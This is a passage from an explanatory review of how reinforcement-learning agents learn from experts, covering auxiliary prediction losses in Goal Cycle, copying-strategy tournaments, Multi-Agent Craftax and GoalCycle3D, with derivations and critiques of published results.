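Here sₜ is the novice's observation at step t, aₜ is the action it took, and Rₜ is its return from then on. The term ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that would make this action more likely in future, so the formula strengthens each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. The novice received no reward in this episode, so every Rₜ is 0, the sum is 0, and the weights don't change. The training data includes the moment when the door opened, but the formula multiplies that step's gradient by zero, so the novice would learn nothing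 from it even after a thousand such demonstrations.

The experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common refinement of this method. PPO weights each action by its advantage, which is how far the outcome exceeded the network's estimate of the return. A new network's estimates are random, so the advantages aren't exactly zero at first. But training also corrects the estimates, and as long as no reward arrives, both the estimates and the advantages shrink towards zero.

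Q-learning runs into the same problem. It learns the values Q(s, a) and picks the action with the highest one. After each step, it reduces the error

(r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

where s′ is the next observation. Early in training the values are small random numbers. Say that Q(s, a) is 0.08 and the best action in s′ has a value of 0.05. With γ = 0.99 and no reward, the target is 0.0495, so the update pulls the values of two neighbouring states together, and the network learns a little about which states follow which. Without any reward, however, all the values drift to zero. If the expert opens the door after that, the target for this new state is 0 + γ × 0 = 0. A network that outputs zero for everything already has the right answer and doesn't need to know anything about doors. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Social Learning*, an earlier version of the same paper,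 tested both methods and settled on PPO, which was more stable and gained more from experts.

The novice can learn the expert's skill only by learning how its own observations change. Without reward, model-free training gives it no incentive to do so.

### Taking one point and stopping

This derivation is exact for the key room, where the novice gets no reward until it reaches the goal. In Goal Cycle, the first goal always gives 1 point and novices soon learn to collect it, so their returns and gradients are not zero. With or without experts nearby, reward-only novices collect that first point and then avoid the goal tiles for the rest of the episode.

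The scoring rule accounts for this. If a novice picks the right next goal with probability q, each further visit is worth on average

q × 1 − (1 − q) × 1.5 = 2.5q − 1.5

which is positive only if q is above 0.6. With three goals, a blind choice has q = 0.5. A novice that has begun to use its memory, or to notice the expert, and now chooses correctly 55% of the time still loses 0.125 points per visit. Training responds by making the visits rarer, and the novice stops getting the experience it would need to improve. (The calculation treats each visit separately. An agent that changed direction after one penalty would come out well ahead, but it would need to have learned that already.)

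Once the novice has settled on stopping after its first point, the zero-gradient argument applies again to the rest of the episode. Rₜ includes only future rewards, and there are none, so every later action has a weight of zero while the experts are circling the goals in plain view. The argument therefore explains why a novice stays with a safe, poor policy after the penalties have driven it there. Ndousse and colleagues also describe the avoidance, but their formal argument covers only the case without reward.

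The experts' training supports this reading. Agents could not learn a good strategy with a large penalty from the start, so the team began with a low penalty and raised it. One expert trained for 81,920 episodes with a penalty of 0.5 before the penalty rose to 1. At 0.5, a blind choice gains 0.25 points on average, so an agent can experiment without losing points on average while it learns the game.

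Novices trained on reward alone can also learn to follow experts in Goal Cycle if the first point is harder to get. *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* describes a variant in which the experts could see the goals as usual but the novice could not. The novice learned a robust habit of following the experts, but it never became as good as they were, since following was all it could do. This result resembles the one from Borsa and colleagues' hidden-goal rooms, and it shows that the network could perceive the experts and use them. When the goals are visible, a novice can collect its one safe point without help.

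### Predicting the next image

In the 2021 experiments, the novice observes its 7-by-7 patch of the grid as a colour image of 27 by 27 pixels. Three convolutional layers, which pick out local visual patterns, and one ordinary layer reduce the image to 192 numbers. A recurrent layer combines these with information carried over from earlier steps into a summary, also of 192 numbers. In a plain PPO agent, two sets of output layers take this summary as input; one selects the action and the other estimates the return.

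Ndousse and colleagues added a third set of output layers. It takes the summary and the novice's chosen action and produces an image, ŝₜ₊₁, which is a guess at the next observation. The prediction loss is the average absolute difference between the guess and what the novice then sees:

L_aux = (1/T) Σₜ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|

where T is the number of steps. The full training objective is

L = L_π + 0.1 L_V + 3 L_aux − 0.00001 L_ent

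L_π is PPO's loss for the policy, and L_V is the squared error of the return estimates. L_ent measures how random the novice's actions are, and subtracting it very slightly encourages the novice to keep trying different ones. The terms are on different scales, so the weight of 3 on prediction doesn't make it thirty times as important as estimating returns.

In the key room example, suppose the network has never received an image of the open door. When the expert stands at the door with a key, the network predicts another image of a closed door. The door is open in the next observation, so some of the predicted pixels are wrong and the loss is above zero. Its gradient changes the new output layers and the shared layers beneath them. Over many such moments, the summary comes to include whatever made the event predictable, such as the presence of an agent with a key at the door. This learning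 requires no reward, and the policy takes the same summary as input.

The network receives the novice's action as an input, but not the expert's. It can therefore predict how the view will shift when the novice turns left. To predict where the expert will be, it has to learn regularities in the expert's behaviour from the pixels alone.

Nothing in the objective rewards copying. Once the novice has predicted the expert's next step, the prediction loss is the same whether or not the novice follows the expert. Its gradient never reaches the layers that turn the summary into an action, which learn only from PPO's own terms. The prediction loss is a bias that the designers built in before learning began, but it doesn't reward any social act.

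The prediction loss covers the whole image and doesn't single out experts. One tile is about 2% of the image, so a network that only misplaces the expert by one tile gets only about 4% of the image wrong. Much of the available improvement comes from predicting how the obstacles and goals shift as the novice moves, which a novice can practise alone. The prediction error fell to a low level in training, though not steadily, because a novice that changes its behaviour meets transitions it hasn't seen before.

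### Five runs of each kind

To test whether the loss made a difference, Ndousse and colleagues trained novices in three-goal Goal Cycle with the standard penalty of 1.5. Social novices shared the world with two experts. The team ran each condition with five random seeds, which determined the network's starting weights and the layouts. A run of 1.5 million episodes took about 30 hours on a desktop computer. They also tried a reconstruction loss, which trained the extra layers to reproduce the current image instead of the next one.

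| Experts present in training | Extra loss | Outcome over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| No | Prediction | Every seed stopped at a return of 1 |
| Yes | None | Every seed stopped at a return of 1 |
| Yes | Reconstruction | Better than 1 on average |
| Yes | Prediction | Best on average, and most seeds beat the experts |

The successful novices needed both the experts and an auxiliary loss to get past the penalties. The prediction loss did not help a solitary agent do so, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that an auxiliary loss makes any agent better at the game.

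Most of the novices with the prediction loss also beat behavioural cloning, which learned directly from the experts' observations and actions. The team had included cloning as an upper limit on what a novice could learn from an expert. A clone reproduces the expert's trial and error, whereas the successful novices found a better strategy. They waited while an expert worked out the order of the goals and bore the consequences of its mistakes, then followed it once that was safe.

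With perfect play, this strategy gains a novice only 0.25 points per episode on average. An expert has to guess its second goal, which earns −0.25 points on average and, with three goals, reveals the order. A novice that takes its first point, waits during the guess and then goes the right way avoids that loss, and from then on the two score at the same rate. So if a novice beats an expert by much more than 0.25 points per episode, the expert must be making further mistakes, or the novice must be better at some other part of the game, such as walking efficiently.

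These novices also learned more than how to follow experts. Ndousse and colleagues tested one successful seed without experts at many points during training. It did well alone early on but later came to depend on the experts. An agent trained with the same loss but no experts never did as well, so the experts apparently helped this novice learn to explore before it learned to rely on them to explore. This result comes from a single seed, however.

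Results varied between runs within each condition. Some novices with an auxiliary loss matched or outperformed the experts, while others never learned the task. An average hides this variation. If four runs end at 20 points and one ends at 1, the mean is 16.2, which doesn't represent any of the runs. The usual confidence intervals assume that results cluster around the mean, so the team plotted each seed instead.

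It is also not entirely clear which loss produced the most striking result, in which four of five seeds beat the experts. In a caption, Ndousse and colleagues attribute this result to a *reconstruction* loss and label the condition "aux rec". In the main text, they write that most seeds with the prediction loss beat the experts and that this loss did better than reconstruction. In the appendix, they use "aux rec" for the agents whose next-image prediction errors they plot, and again for a network with next-state prediction layers. Elsewhere they call the reconstruction agents "solo", although those agents trained with experts. The 2020 version uses a separate, unambiguous name for each method. The most likely explanation is that "aux rec" is a wrong label for the prediction agents and that the four seeds are theirs.

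If four of five seeds succeeded with the prediction loss and none of five succeeded without it, the difference from the reward-only novices is probably not luck. If the loss had no effect, all four successes would fall in the group with the loss only 5 times in 210, or about 2.4% of the time. The success rate is much less certain, because four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

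If the caption is correct as written, the case for prediction in particular is much weaker. Reconstruction also gives the network something to learn from an expert's unexpected action, because a network that has never seen an open door will reconstruct one badly. The zero-gradient argument therefore supports either loss. Prediction has the added advantage that the network must learn how one situation leads to the next, including what the expert tends to do. Ndousse and colleagues think this is why it did better, but with five seeds and such uneven results, one or two lucky runs could reverse the ranking. They also didn't test a loss that covered everything in the image except the other agents, which would have shown whether predicting the expert mattered at all.

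### Taking the habit to new worlds

A novice that has learned to use experts should still be able to use them in a world where its other skills help little. Ndousse and colleagues checked this in the transfer tests mentioned earlier. The new worlds were Goal Cycle with four goals, a 17-by-17 grid called Four Rooms and a 19-by-19 maze, each with its own experts. In Four Rooms and the maze, walls hide a single goal that moves between episodes, and the agent has limited time to find it. The novices had probably never seen walls like these.

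Agents trained alone did poorly in all three worlds, but this is a weak comparison because they had never learned the original game either and could only take one goal and stop. Behavioural cloning is a better comparison, since the clones had learned from the same experts. The clones also did poorly in all three worlds, and worse than the three-goal experts they had copied. Clones tend to fail in situations outside their recordings, and here every situation was new.

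The most informative comparison is with the three-goal experts. They had mastered the original game and had also trained with a prediction loss, but in the four-goal version they repeatedly went to the wrong goal and earned large negative scores. One plausible reason is that a single penalty reveals the order of three goals but not of four. With four goals, a wrong move from A to B rules out only two of the six possible orders, so an agent that has learned to reverse direction after a penalty will often be penalized again.

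The novices that had learned beside experts with the prediction loss beat the three-goal experts in both the four-goal game and the maze. They knew no more about the four-goal order than the other agents did, but they could wait for a new expert to find it. In the maze, they could follow an expert to the goal. That result, like the one in Borsa and colleagues' nine-room maze, shows that the habit of using experts carried over, rather than any skill at mazes. The four-goal result is stronger evidence because the novices had to stay away from the goals while the expert's choices were still unreliable.

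This behaviour depended on the original game penalising exploration. Agents trained without the penalty had learned to solve the task alone, so they did about as well with four goals as the three-goal experts.

### Modelling other agents explicitly

A network that predicts images has to discover for itself that some of the pixels belong to another agent with habits of its own. Other methods build this in. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also added a loss to a model-free agent, but trained it to predict the other agent's next action. Their loss is

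L_AM = −(1/M) Σⱼ aⱼ log âⱼ

where aⱼ is the action that the other agent took at step j, âⱼ is the probability that the network gave to that action, and M is the number of steps. The network therefore needs to be told what the other agent did. In one design, the action prediction and the policy share every layer except their outputs. In the other, the features that the network uses for the prediction also feed directly into the policy.

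In one test, the agent and a scripted partner had to carry an object to a goal together. In the other, the agent fought a scripted opponent in a small version of Pommerman, a game in which players try to catch each other in bomb blasts. Both designs earned more reward than plain A3C, over ten runs of the carrying task and five of the game. In Pommerman, the agents with the extra loss learned to block the opponent's way so that the flames caught it, which the A3C agents never managed.

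Hernandez-Leal and colleagues show that an agent responds better to others if it can predict them, but not that it learns from them. The partner in the carrying task moved partly at random and had little skill to pass on, and an agent that traps its opponent has not learned anything the opponent knows. The agents also received frequent rewards, so they never faced the problem of the key room.

Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, went further and had the agent infer what others want. Their method splits any reward into two parts:

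R(s, a) = Φ(s, a) · w

Φ is the same for all agents and lists the features of an event that could matter to them, such as picking up a red coin or a green one. The vector w contains one agent's preferences among these features. For each agent k, the method learns Ψᵏ(s, a), the discounted total of each feature that agent k can expect to collect after taking action a in state s. The product Ψᵏ(s, a) · w is then the value, for an agent with preferences w, of behaving like agent k.

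The learner first adjusts Ψᵏ and wᵏ until they explain the actions that each of the others took. It then finds features Φ that are consistent with all of them, and learns its own preferences from its own rewards. When it has to act, it considers what every agent it has watched would achieve, as well as what it would achieve itself, and values each by its own preferences:

π(s) = argmax_a max_k Ψᵏ(s, a) · w_own

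Suppose the features count red and green coins, and the learner wants only green ones, so its w is (0, 1). One agent would go left and expect to collect 3 red coins and 1 green. Another would go right and expect to collect 4 green. Behaving like the first is worth 1 to the learner and behaving like the second is worth 4, so it goes right, and it can use other agents this way without sharing their goals.

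Filos and colleagues tested this in a highway driving simulator. When the other cars had the same goal as the learner, pure imitation learned fastest, but their method was competitive and beat a reinforcement learner that was also trained to predict the others' actions. When the other cars stood still and offered nothing useful to learn, imitation did badly and their method did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method beat everything else when the drivers had a mixture of preferences, and also in FruitBot, a more complex game played from pixels. Each result is an average of only three runs.

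This flexibility depends on information that a novice in Goal Cycle doesn't have. The learner needs every other agent's states and actions, labeled by agent. A car might estimate these for the cars around it, but with errors that the experiments leave out. An image-prediction loss needs only the novice's own observations, but Ndousse and colleagues tested it only with experts that had the same goal as the novice. They leave experts with other goals to future work.

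### What later work adds

Nobody appears to have published an exact replication of the five-seed comparison by late 2026. One would be easier to run now because EnvPool's *MarlGrid* reimplements the Goal Cycle worlds from the original code, in a library that runs many copies of a world at once. The closest attempt is by Ye and colleagues (2025), whose novices gained nothing from a similar loss in their survival game. Besides the limits described earlier, that test used a slightly different loss, in which the network predicted only the other players, because agents that also had to predict their own surroundings did significantly worse. In Goal Cycle, predicting the surroundings was most of the task.

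Prediction losses have continued to help in cooperative games. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a team of agents that exchange messages learned to predict one another's movements and other features of the world. Performance rose by 16% on average, with about 8% more computing time, and predicting movement helped more than predicting rewards. *ColorGrid* (2025) uses a loss for predicting which colour of block is currently the goal, and it made training more stable and more successful. But that network learns from labels that give the correct colour, and a novice in Goal Cycle that had such labels for the correct order would hardly need an expert.

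Other recent work suggests that a model-free agent doesn't always need an auxiliary loss to learn to represent another agent. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents with PPO in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. The partners differed in how fast they were at each job, and the agent could decide which job its partner did. The agent received only the shared reward for soup. The team then trained linear classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The classifiers did no better than chance at the start of an episode and became more accurate as the agent saw more of its partner, including partners it had never met in training. They were much less accurate when the agent couldn't influence what its partner did.

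This fits Ndousse and colleagues' explanation better than it may seem to. A cook earns rewards throughout the episode, and the number depends on how well it knows its partner, so the ordinary gradient contains information about the partner from the start. By contrast, an expert's success in the key room changes nothing for the novice until the novice can open the door itself. The cooks also learned how fast their partners were, rather than learning from them how to cook.

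A designer can also avoid the zero-gradient problem without prediction, by letting the expert's behaviour change the novice's values directly. Keßler and colleagues (2026) did this with their bonus for actions the expert had taken. When the expert opens a door, the novice's value for opening doors rises, even if the novice has never had a reward. In training, their model-free learners did as well as those that built an internal map.

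## How much depends on the cost of learning alone?

The novices that learned from experts in Goal Cycle had a prediction loss, but also a strong incentive to watch, because they were penalized 1.5 points for each wrong goal. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) chose this penalty deliberately. In *Multi-agent Social Reinforcement Learning Improves Generalization*, an early version of the Goal Cycle paper, they explain that they designed the game around two findings about people and other animals: individuals rely on others most when learning alone is difficult or unsafe, and they prefer to learn from those who seem successful.

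Biologists expect animals to copy selectively. Copying saves the effort and risk of trial and error, but the copied information may be wrong or out of date, so copying should become more attractive as learning alone becomes harder or riskier. Van Leeuwen and Call (2016), in *Conservatism and “copy-if-better” in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, describe it as the preferred way to get information when learning alone is hard or risky. Guppies that already know where to find food usually ignore what other guppies do, but they follow the shoal if using that knowledge would mean leaving it and losing sight of it. Captive monkeys given puzzle boxes that each opened in two ways seem to have learned the method from one another only for the difficult boxes.

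Copying also has a limit, because somebody has to explore. A few copiers among many explorers do well, but if everyone copies, nobody notices when the world changes. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Most theory therefore predicted that a successful population would combine copying with individual learning. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether people explore less when they can watch others explore.

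### A tournament for copying strategies

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, tested this prediction with a computer tournament that had a first prize of €10,000. Each simulation contained 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours, each with its own payoff. Most payoffs were small and a few were large, and each had a fixed chance of changing in every round. An agent made one move per round:

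- **Innovate** gave it accurate information about the payoff of a random behaviour that it didn't know.
- **Observe** showed it a behaviour that another agent was performing, with some chance of error in the behaviour or the payoff.
- **Exploit** performed a behaviour that it already knew. This was the only move that earned anything.

Agents died at random, after 50 rounds on average, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to reproduce. Offspring usually inherited their parent's strategy, and a strategy's score was its average share of the population late in the simulation. The organisers received 104 entries and first matched them in pairs. The best ten then competed together under many conditions.

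Innovate and Observe each took one round, so learning alone took no longer than copying. Observe was arguably less productive, since in the first stage it added nothing to an agent's repertoire 53% of the time, mostly because the agent already knew the behaviour it saw. Even so, the strategies in first, second, fourth and sixth place used Observe for at least 95% of their learning moves. When the organisers altered the winner so that it learned only by Innovate, it came last among the ten.

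(Both Ndousse and colleagues and Ye and colleagues describe winning strategies as copying on more than 90% of their turns. The figure is for learning moves. An agent that really copied on 90% of its turns would earn nothing on any of them, and the best strategies spent little of their time learning.)

Copying paid because agents tended to perform the best behaviour they knew. This filtered the information for anyone watching. The payoffs came from an exponential distribution, so the size of the effect is easy to calculate. If the average payoff is 1, a random new behaviour is worth 1 on average. A demonstrator that has found k behaviours at random and performs the best of them shows one with an average payoff of

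1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

which is 1.5 for two behaviours and about 2.28 for five, as long as the payoffs haven't changed in the meantime. Copying a random agent therefore beats trying a random behaviour even if the copier can't see the payoff. In modified simulations where copiers could not benefit from this filtering, copying did poorly.

Copying can therefore be worthwhile even when exploration carries no special penalty, provided that the demonstrators have something worth copying. But among the ten finalists, the strategies that did best in the tournament tended to have the lowest average payoffs when everyone used the same strategy. Pure copiers discovered new behaviours only through copying errors. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, report that when they removed these errors, heavier copying went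 with lower average payoffs.

### Learning to copy from reward

People wrote the tournament's strategies, and a single Observe move added a behaviour directly to an agent's repertoire. A novice in Goal Cycle has no such move. The tournament shows that copying can be valuable, but not whether an agent would discover this from its own rewards.

Ha and Jeong (2022), in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent on a task in which 100 agents looked for good solutions to a problem. Each solution was a string of 15 binary digits. The effect of one digit depended on several others, so an agent couldn't reliably improve its solution by changing one digit at a time. At every step, each agent received information about three randomly chosen others, including their solutions and payoffs, and then produced a new solution.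 Its reward was its own payoff.

All the agents used the same network. At first they ignored one another and produced random solutions. After about 1,500 training epochs they began copying the most common solution they saw, and by about 2,500 they had switched to copying the best one. By the end of training, they copied the best solution only when it beat their own, and otherwise searched at random. The final network averaged a payoff of 83.03, compared with 77.54 for the best of 12 hand-written strategies.

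Ha and Jeong used no exploration penalty and no reward for copying, but they made copying very easy. The network received other agents' solutions in the same format it had to produce, with payoffs attached, and it got a reward after every step. It had to learn which inputs were solutions and which were payoffs, but it never had to find another agent in an image or work out what that agent had done. Even so, it needed far more training when the researchers withheld the ranking of payoffs. So whether reward leads an agent to copy depends on how hard copying is to learn, as well as on how hard it is to manage alone.

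Something similar may be true of people. Researchers have described at least 26 human strategies for learning from others, such as copying the majority. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) argues that a simple, general mechanism for learning from reward can explain key parts of this list.

### Goal Cycle without the penalty

In Goal Cycle, the designers can change the cost of learning alone directly. If the penalty for a wrong goal is p, a blind choice between the two remaining goals is worth on average

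0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × p

If both play perfectly otherwise, this guess is the only difference between an expert and a novice that waits for it.

| Penalty p | Average value of a blind guess | Gain from waiting for an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Waiting helps a novice only if the penalty is above 1. Without a penalty, a novice that waits gives up half a point on average, and it could have learned the order just as well by guessing. A novice that plays badly alone could still gain from following an expert at any penalty. With four goals, the threshold for the first guess drops to 0.5, because a blind choice is right only one time in three.

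Ndousse and colleagues found that novices trained with the standard penalty of 1.5 came to rely on the experts, while novices trained without a penalty learned to solve the game alone, as we would expect from the calculation.

The evidence for this is indirect. In the four-goal game, the no-penalty novices' scores resembled those of the three-goal experts, and the researchers inferred from this how the novices had learned. A more direct test would be to hide the experts in the original game and check whether the no-penalty novices' scores fell. The results chart also mistakenly repeats the previous chart's caption, and the text doesn't give the number of training runs.

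In the 2020 version, Ndousse and colleagues write that adjusting the penalty lets them control how strong an incentive agents have to attend to one another. The comparison fits this claim, but it covers only two penalty values, so it can't show whether reliance on experts grows gradually with the penalty or appears suddenly somewhere around 1.

A high penalty isn't enough, either, since the novices trained on reward alone faced the same penalty and still ignored the experts. The disadvantage of learning alone doesn't have to be a penalty. In Borsa and colleagues' hidden-goal rooms, a novice that searched alone lost only time.

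### A colour that shows success

The second idea behind Goal Cycle was to let agents see who was doing well. Biologists call a sign of this kind a prestige cue. In Goal Cycle the cue is an agent's colour, which depends on a running total of its recent rewards, c:

c_{t+1} = 0.99 c_t + r_t, if the reward r_t is zero or positive

c_{t+1} = 0, if r_t is negative

The agent's colour is then a mixture of blue and red, in which the share of blue is

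σ(c) = 1/(1 + e^(−c))

Suppose an agent's total, c, starts at 0. When the agent reaches its first goal, the total rises to 1, which makes the agent 73% blue. If it reaches another correct goal ten steps later, the total has decayed to 0.90 and rises to 1.90, which makes the agent 87% blue. A wrong goal would have reset the total to 0. The formula as printed makes an agent at 0 half red and half blue, although the text describes such an agent as red.

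The colour identifies experts and also makes the result of each choice visible to other agents. When an expert tries a wrong goal, a watching novice can see the colour change. An agent can also see its own colour, so it can tell whether its last choice was right.

Ndousse and colleagues assume that this cue is available. Many experts a robot might learn from, such as a person loading a dishwasher, provide no such cue. The study's results therefore don't show how well a novice would learn from experts whose success is harder to see.

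Other evidence suggests that a cue like this is helpful but not always necessary. Copying won the copying tournament even though the agents couldn't recognise one another, so no strategy could favour prestigious individuals. People can also infer success from behaviour. In *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (2022), participants couldn't see how many points other players were earning. They selectively copied players who seemed to be exploiting a good spot, but only when they were earning nothing themselves. A novice in Goal Cycle could similarly infer that an expert is succeeding if it keeps circling the goals, although this would be harder to learn than responding to blue.

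*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* describes a quiz with 225 participants, in which some groups could see information about others' success or prestige. Copying predicted a higher score in those groups. The evidence that it did so in the control groups was weaker, but the estimates for the two kinds of group overlap too much to show that the cues made copying more useful. Most participants copied rarely, and 68 never did. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes the same pattern in earlier laboratory work, where several research groups found that people copy less than they should, so failing to use available experts isn't limited to artificial agents.

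### Experts in an open world

Ye and colleagues' survival game, Multi-Agent Craftax, has no penalty for trying the wrong thing, but it is dangerous. Players need food, water and sleep, and zombies and skeletons attack them. A player earns 1 point for each achievement and gains or loses a tenth of a point for each point of health it gains or loses. Repeating an achievement earns nothing more. Achievements depend on one another, so a player needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, for example, and a table to make the pickaxe. Each player sees a 7-by-9 patch of the world. In most of the experiments, players received this view as a list of numbers instead of an image. When another player was in view, the list could include that player's position, direction, health and possessions, so the novices didn't have to work out which pixels belonged to an expert.

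The agents learned by independent PPO, in which each agent runs PPO on its own experience and shares no information with the others. Every experiment had four agents and ran for 100 million steps. Ye and colleagues first trained the experts this way, then fixed their weights and trained a novice beside them. Some novices also had an auxiliary loss for predicting the other players. The average number of achievements per episode, out of 22, was as follows:

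| What the novice could see in training | No extra loss | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 15.44 ± 1.28 | not reported |
| An expert throughout | 14.44 ± 1.37 | 15.44 ± 1.35 |
| An expert for the first 50 steps of each episode | 14.68 ± 1.31 | 15.12 ± 1.29 |

The experts themselves averaged 15.84 ± 1.78. Putting these numbers into the formula for the cultural transmission score gives

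without the loss: ½(14.44 − 15.44)/15.84 + ½(14.68 − 15.44)/15.84 ≈ −0.056

with the loss: ½(15.44 − 15.44)/15.84 + ½(15.12 − 15.44)/15.84 ≈ −0.010

Ye and colleagues give the same values in their text, but the caption of their table swaps the two labels. A reader who relied on the caption would think the loss had made things worse.

Neither score is distinguishable from zero, since the published errors are about 0.08. These errors are probably slightly too small, because they match a calculation that treats the two halves of the formula as independent, although both subtract the same solo score. Accounting for the shared score raises the errors to about 0.10.

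### What the null result can show

Even a novice that learned everything these experts knew would have scored only about 0.025, less than a third of the published error. To score twice that error, the novices would have needed about 18 achievements, two more than the experts managed. The experiment had almost no chance of detecting successful learning from these experts, so its failure to detect any is weak evidence that agents can't learn this way.

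Better experts would make a fairer test. Ye and colleagues mention an earlier agent that, after a billion steps, consistently completed around 90% of the achievements in the single-player game, or almost 20 of the 22. If the expert were that good and the solo score stayed the same, a novice that caught up would score about 0.22, which would be much easier to detect.

The score here also measures something different from the original score, because it compares separately trained agents. Suppose an expert's example helps a novice learn to build a furnace, and the novice can then do it anywhere. The score in Multi-Agent Craftax would rise, but the original score would not, because the same network would do just as well alone. The score of −0.010 also compares agents that differ in both the loss and whether experts were visible, since no novice trained with the loss but without visible experts.

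The loss does seem to have taught the agents to make good predictions. One network that Ye and colleagues inspected correctly predicted that another player would shift right in its view if it moved left, and its predictions of where that player would go next were sensible. But the loss didn't help agents that trained together from scratch either, and it lowered their success rate on almost every achievement. Predicting other players' movements may not help an agent much with learning tasks such as making an iron pickaxe.

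The results also fit the theory of costly learning. Novices that couldn't see an expert still reached 15.44 achievements, so learning alone was manageable in this game despite the zombies. A stronger test would focus on achievements that novices rarely reach alone.

### Using somebody else's table

The agents in Multi-Agent Craftax did benefit from each other in a different way, by using each other's tables. Placing a table uses up wood, and a player is rewarded only for the first one it places, so it makes sense to use a table that is already there. The four agents that learned from scratch used their own tables less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked among the four players' tables at random.

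This doesn't require any learning from behaviour, because a table would be just as useful if its builder were invisible or dead.

An agent could also learn something from using a table. Suppose a novice that has never gathered enough wood to place a table finds one and makes a pickaxe there. It has discovered what tables are for and now has a reason to build them. This would be social learning under van Leeuwen and Call's definition, which includes learning from another animal's products. Counting table uses can't distinguish this learning from saving wood. A further test could put the trained agents in a world without other players and measure whether they make tools more often than agents that had always been alone.

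Novices that couldn't see the experts could still use the tables, which may have raised the solo score and left even less room for improvement when experts were visible.

### Proximity, shared reward and competition

Ye and colleagues measured proximity as the fraction of steps in which players could see one another. Proximity was low in ordinary training, and they suspected that this kept the novices from learning. The bonus for staying in view, described in the first section, raised proximity but reduced achievements.

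Their explanation is that an agent that can't yet learn from others gains nothing by staying near them, and loses time it could have spent exploring and collecting resources. But an agent that never stays near others also never gets the experience it would need to learn from them. The bonus doesn't test this explanation very well, because it changes what the agents are trying to maximise. They may have given up achievements simply because following another player earned more reward.

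The team also changed how the agents' interests were related, again with all four learning from scratch. When the agents shared one collective reward, they stayed closer together but completed fewer achievements. In a competitive version, an agent gained 1 point for attacking another player, and the victim lost half a point. The players kept further apart, and achievements fell again. Ye and colleagues suggest that distance may have contributed to this fall. A simpler explanation is that an attack earned as many points as an achievement, so agents spent time attacking that they could have spent on other things.

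A shared reward is probably a problem because an agent can learn less from it about its own actions. If three teammates collect wood while the fourth wanders, the fourth receives the same reward and may learn that wandering works. Ha and Jeong ran into the same difficulty when they rewarded their agents with the group's average payoff, and their network had trouble learning.

Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Craftax*, found a similar pattern in a separate benchmark with the same name, built on a longer and harder version of the game. They trained groups of different sizes for a billion steps, without experts, and ran each condition three times. With a shared reward, the average return per agent fell as the group grew. With individual rewards, the differences between group sizes were smaller, which suggests that part of the fall came from uncertainty about which agent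 had earned the reward. Competition for resources probably also contributed, because agents in larger groups collected less food, water and stone even when each was rewarded only for its own achievements. Such scarcity gives agents a reason to spread out, which makes them lose sight of others they might have learned from.

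## What did few-shot imitation of a demonstrator require?

In Multi-Agent Craftax, players often lost sight of one another, and they did fairly well alone. In 2022, Bhoopchand and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a world where, by contrast, an agent could sense other players in every direction, and an expert knew something the agent was very unlikely to guess (final version in *Nature Communications*, November 2023). The team wanted few-shot imitation of the expert's route in worlds the agent had never seen. They succeeded only with an extra loss that made the agent keep track of the expert. Without that loss, the agents scored nothing, even though the expert was showing them exactly what they needed to know.

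### Goal Cycle in three dimensions

GoalCycle3D turns Goal Cycle into a simulated landscape. Its worlds are squares of bumpy ground between 16 and 37 metres across. Players have to walk round tall obstacles and jump over flat ones. The goals are coloured spheres, 4.5 metres wide in a world 20 metres across. A program generates the terrain and obstacles and picks the positions and order of the goals at random.

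The scoring is much the same as in Goal Cycle, but the agent loses only 1 point for a wrong goal. After a mistake, it continues as if the wrong goal had been its first. The agent can follow the order in either direction, so the second goal is fairly easy to guess. With five goals, two of the remaining four are next to the first in the order, so a random choice scores zero on average. After that the direction is fixed and only one of the other four goals is right, so a random choice loses half a point on average. An agent that keeps choosing at random loses about 0.2 points per goal in the long run.

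A player that knew the whole order of goals scored far more than one that knew only part of it. Bhoopchand and colleagues had a scripted player repeat all or part of the correct order in a five-goal game, in a flat world 32 metres across. It averaged 23.5 points with the whole order, 12.6 with four of the goals, 8.3 with three and 1.2 with two.

The experts in training are scripted bots that receive the correct order from the start and navigate with a map supplied by the game engine. The agent has to rely instead on simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distances with beams of light. Its 196 rays form a 14 by 14 grid that covers every direction. Each ray returns the distance and type of the first thing it hits, plus the colour if it is a goal. One type is "avatar", meaning a player's body, so the agent doesn't have to work out which pixels belong to the expert, unlike novices in the original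 Goal Cycle.

But the sensor is coarse, with neighbouring rays about 26 degrees apart horizontally. At a distance of 10 metres, the gaps between them are about 4.5 metres wide. An expert a metre wide could easily stand in a gap, while at least one ray would almost always hit a goal. The agent therefore has to combine what it sensed at different moments to keep track of a distant expert.

The agent controls its body with five numbers, which control moving forwards or backwards, moving sideways, turning, looking up or down, and jumping or crouching. It never receives the expert's actions, so it has to work out for itself which movements lead to the same places.

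### Training on reward, with fixed weights afterwards

The agent learns by maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), a model-free method. For each state s, MPO samples 100 possible actions and gives each action a a weight proportional to

exp(Q(s, a)/η)

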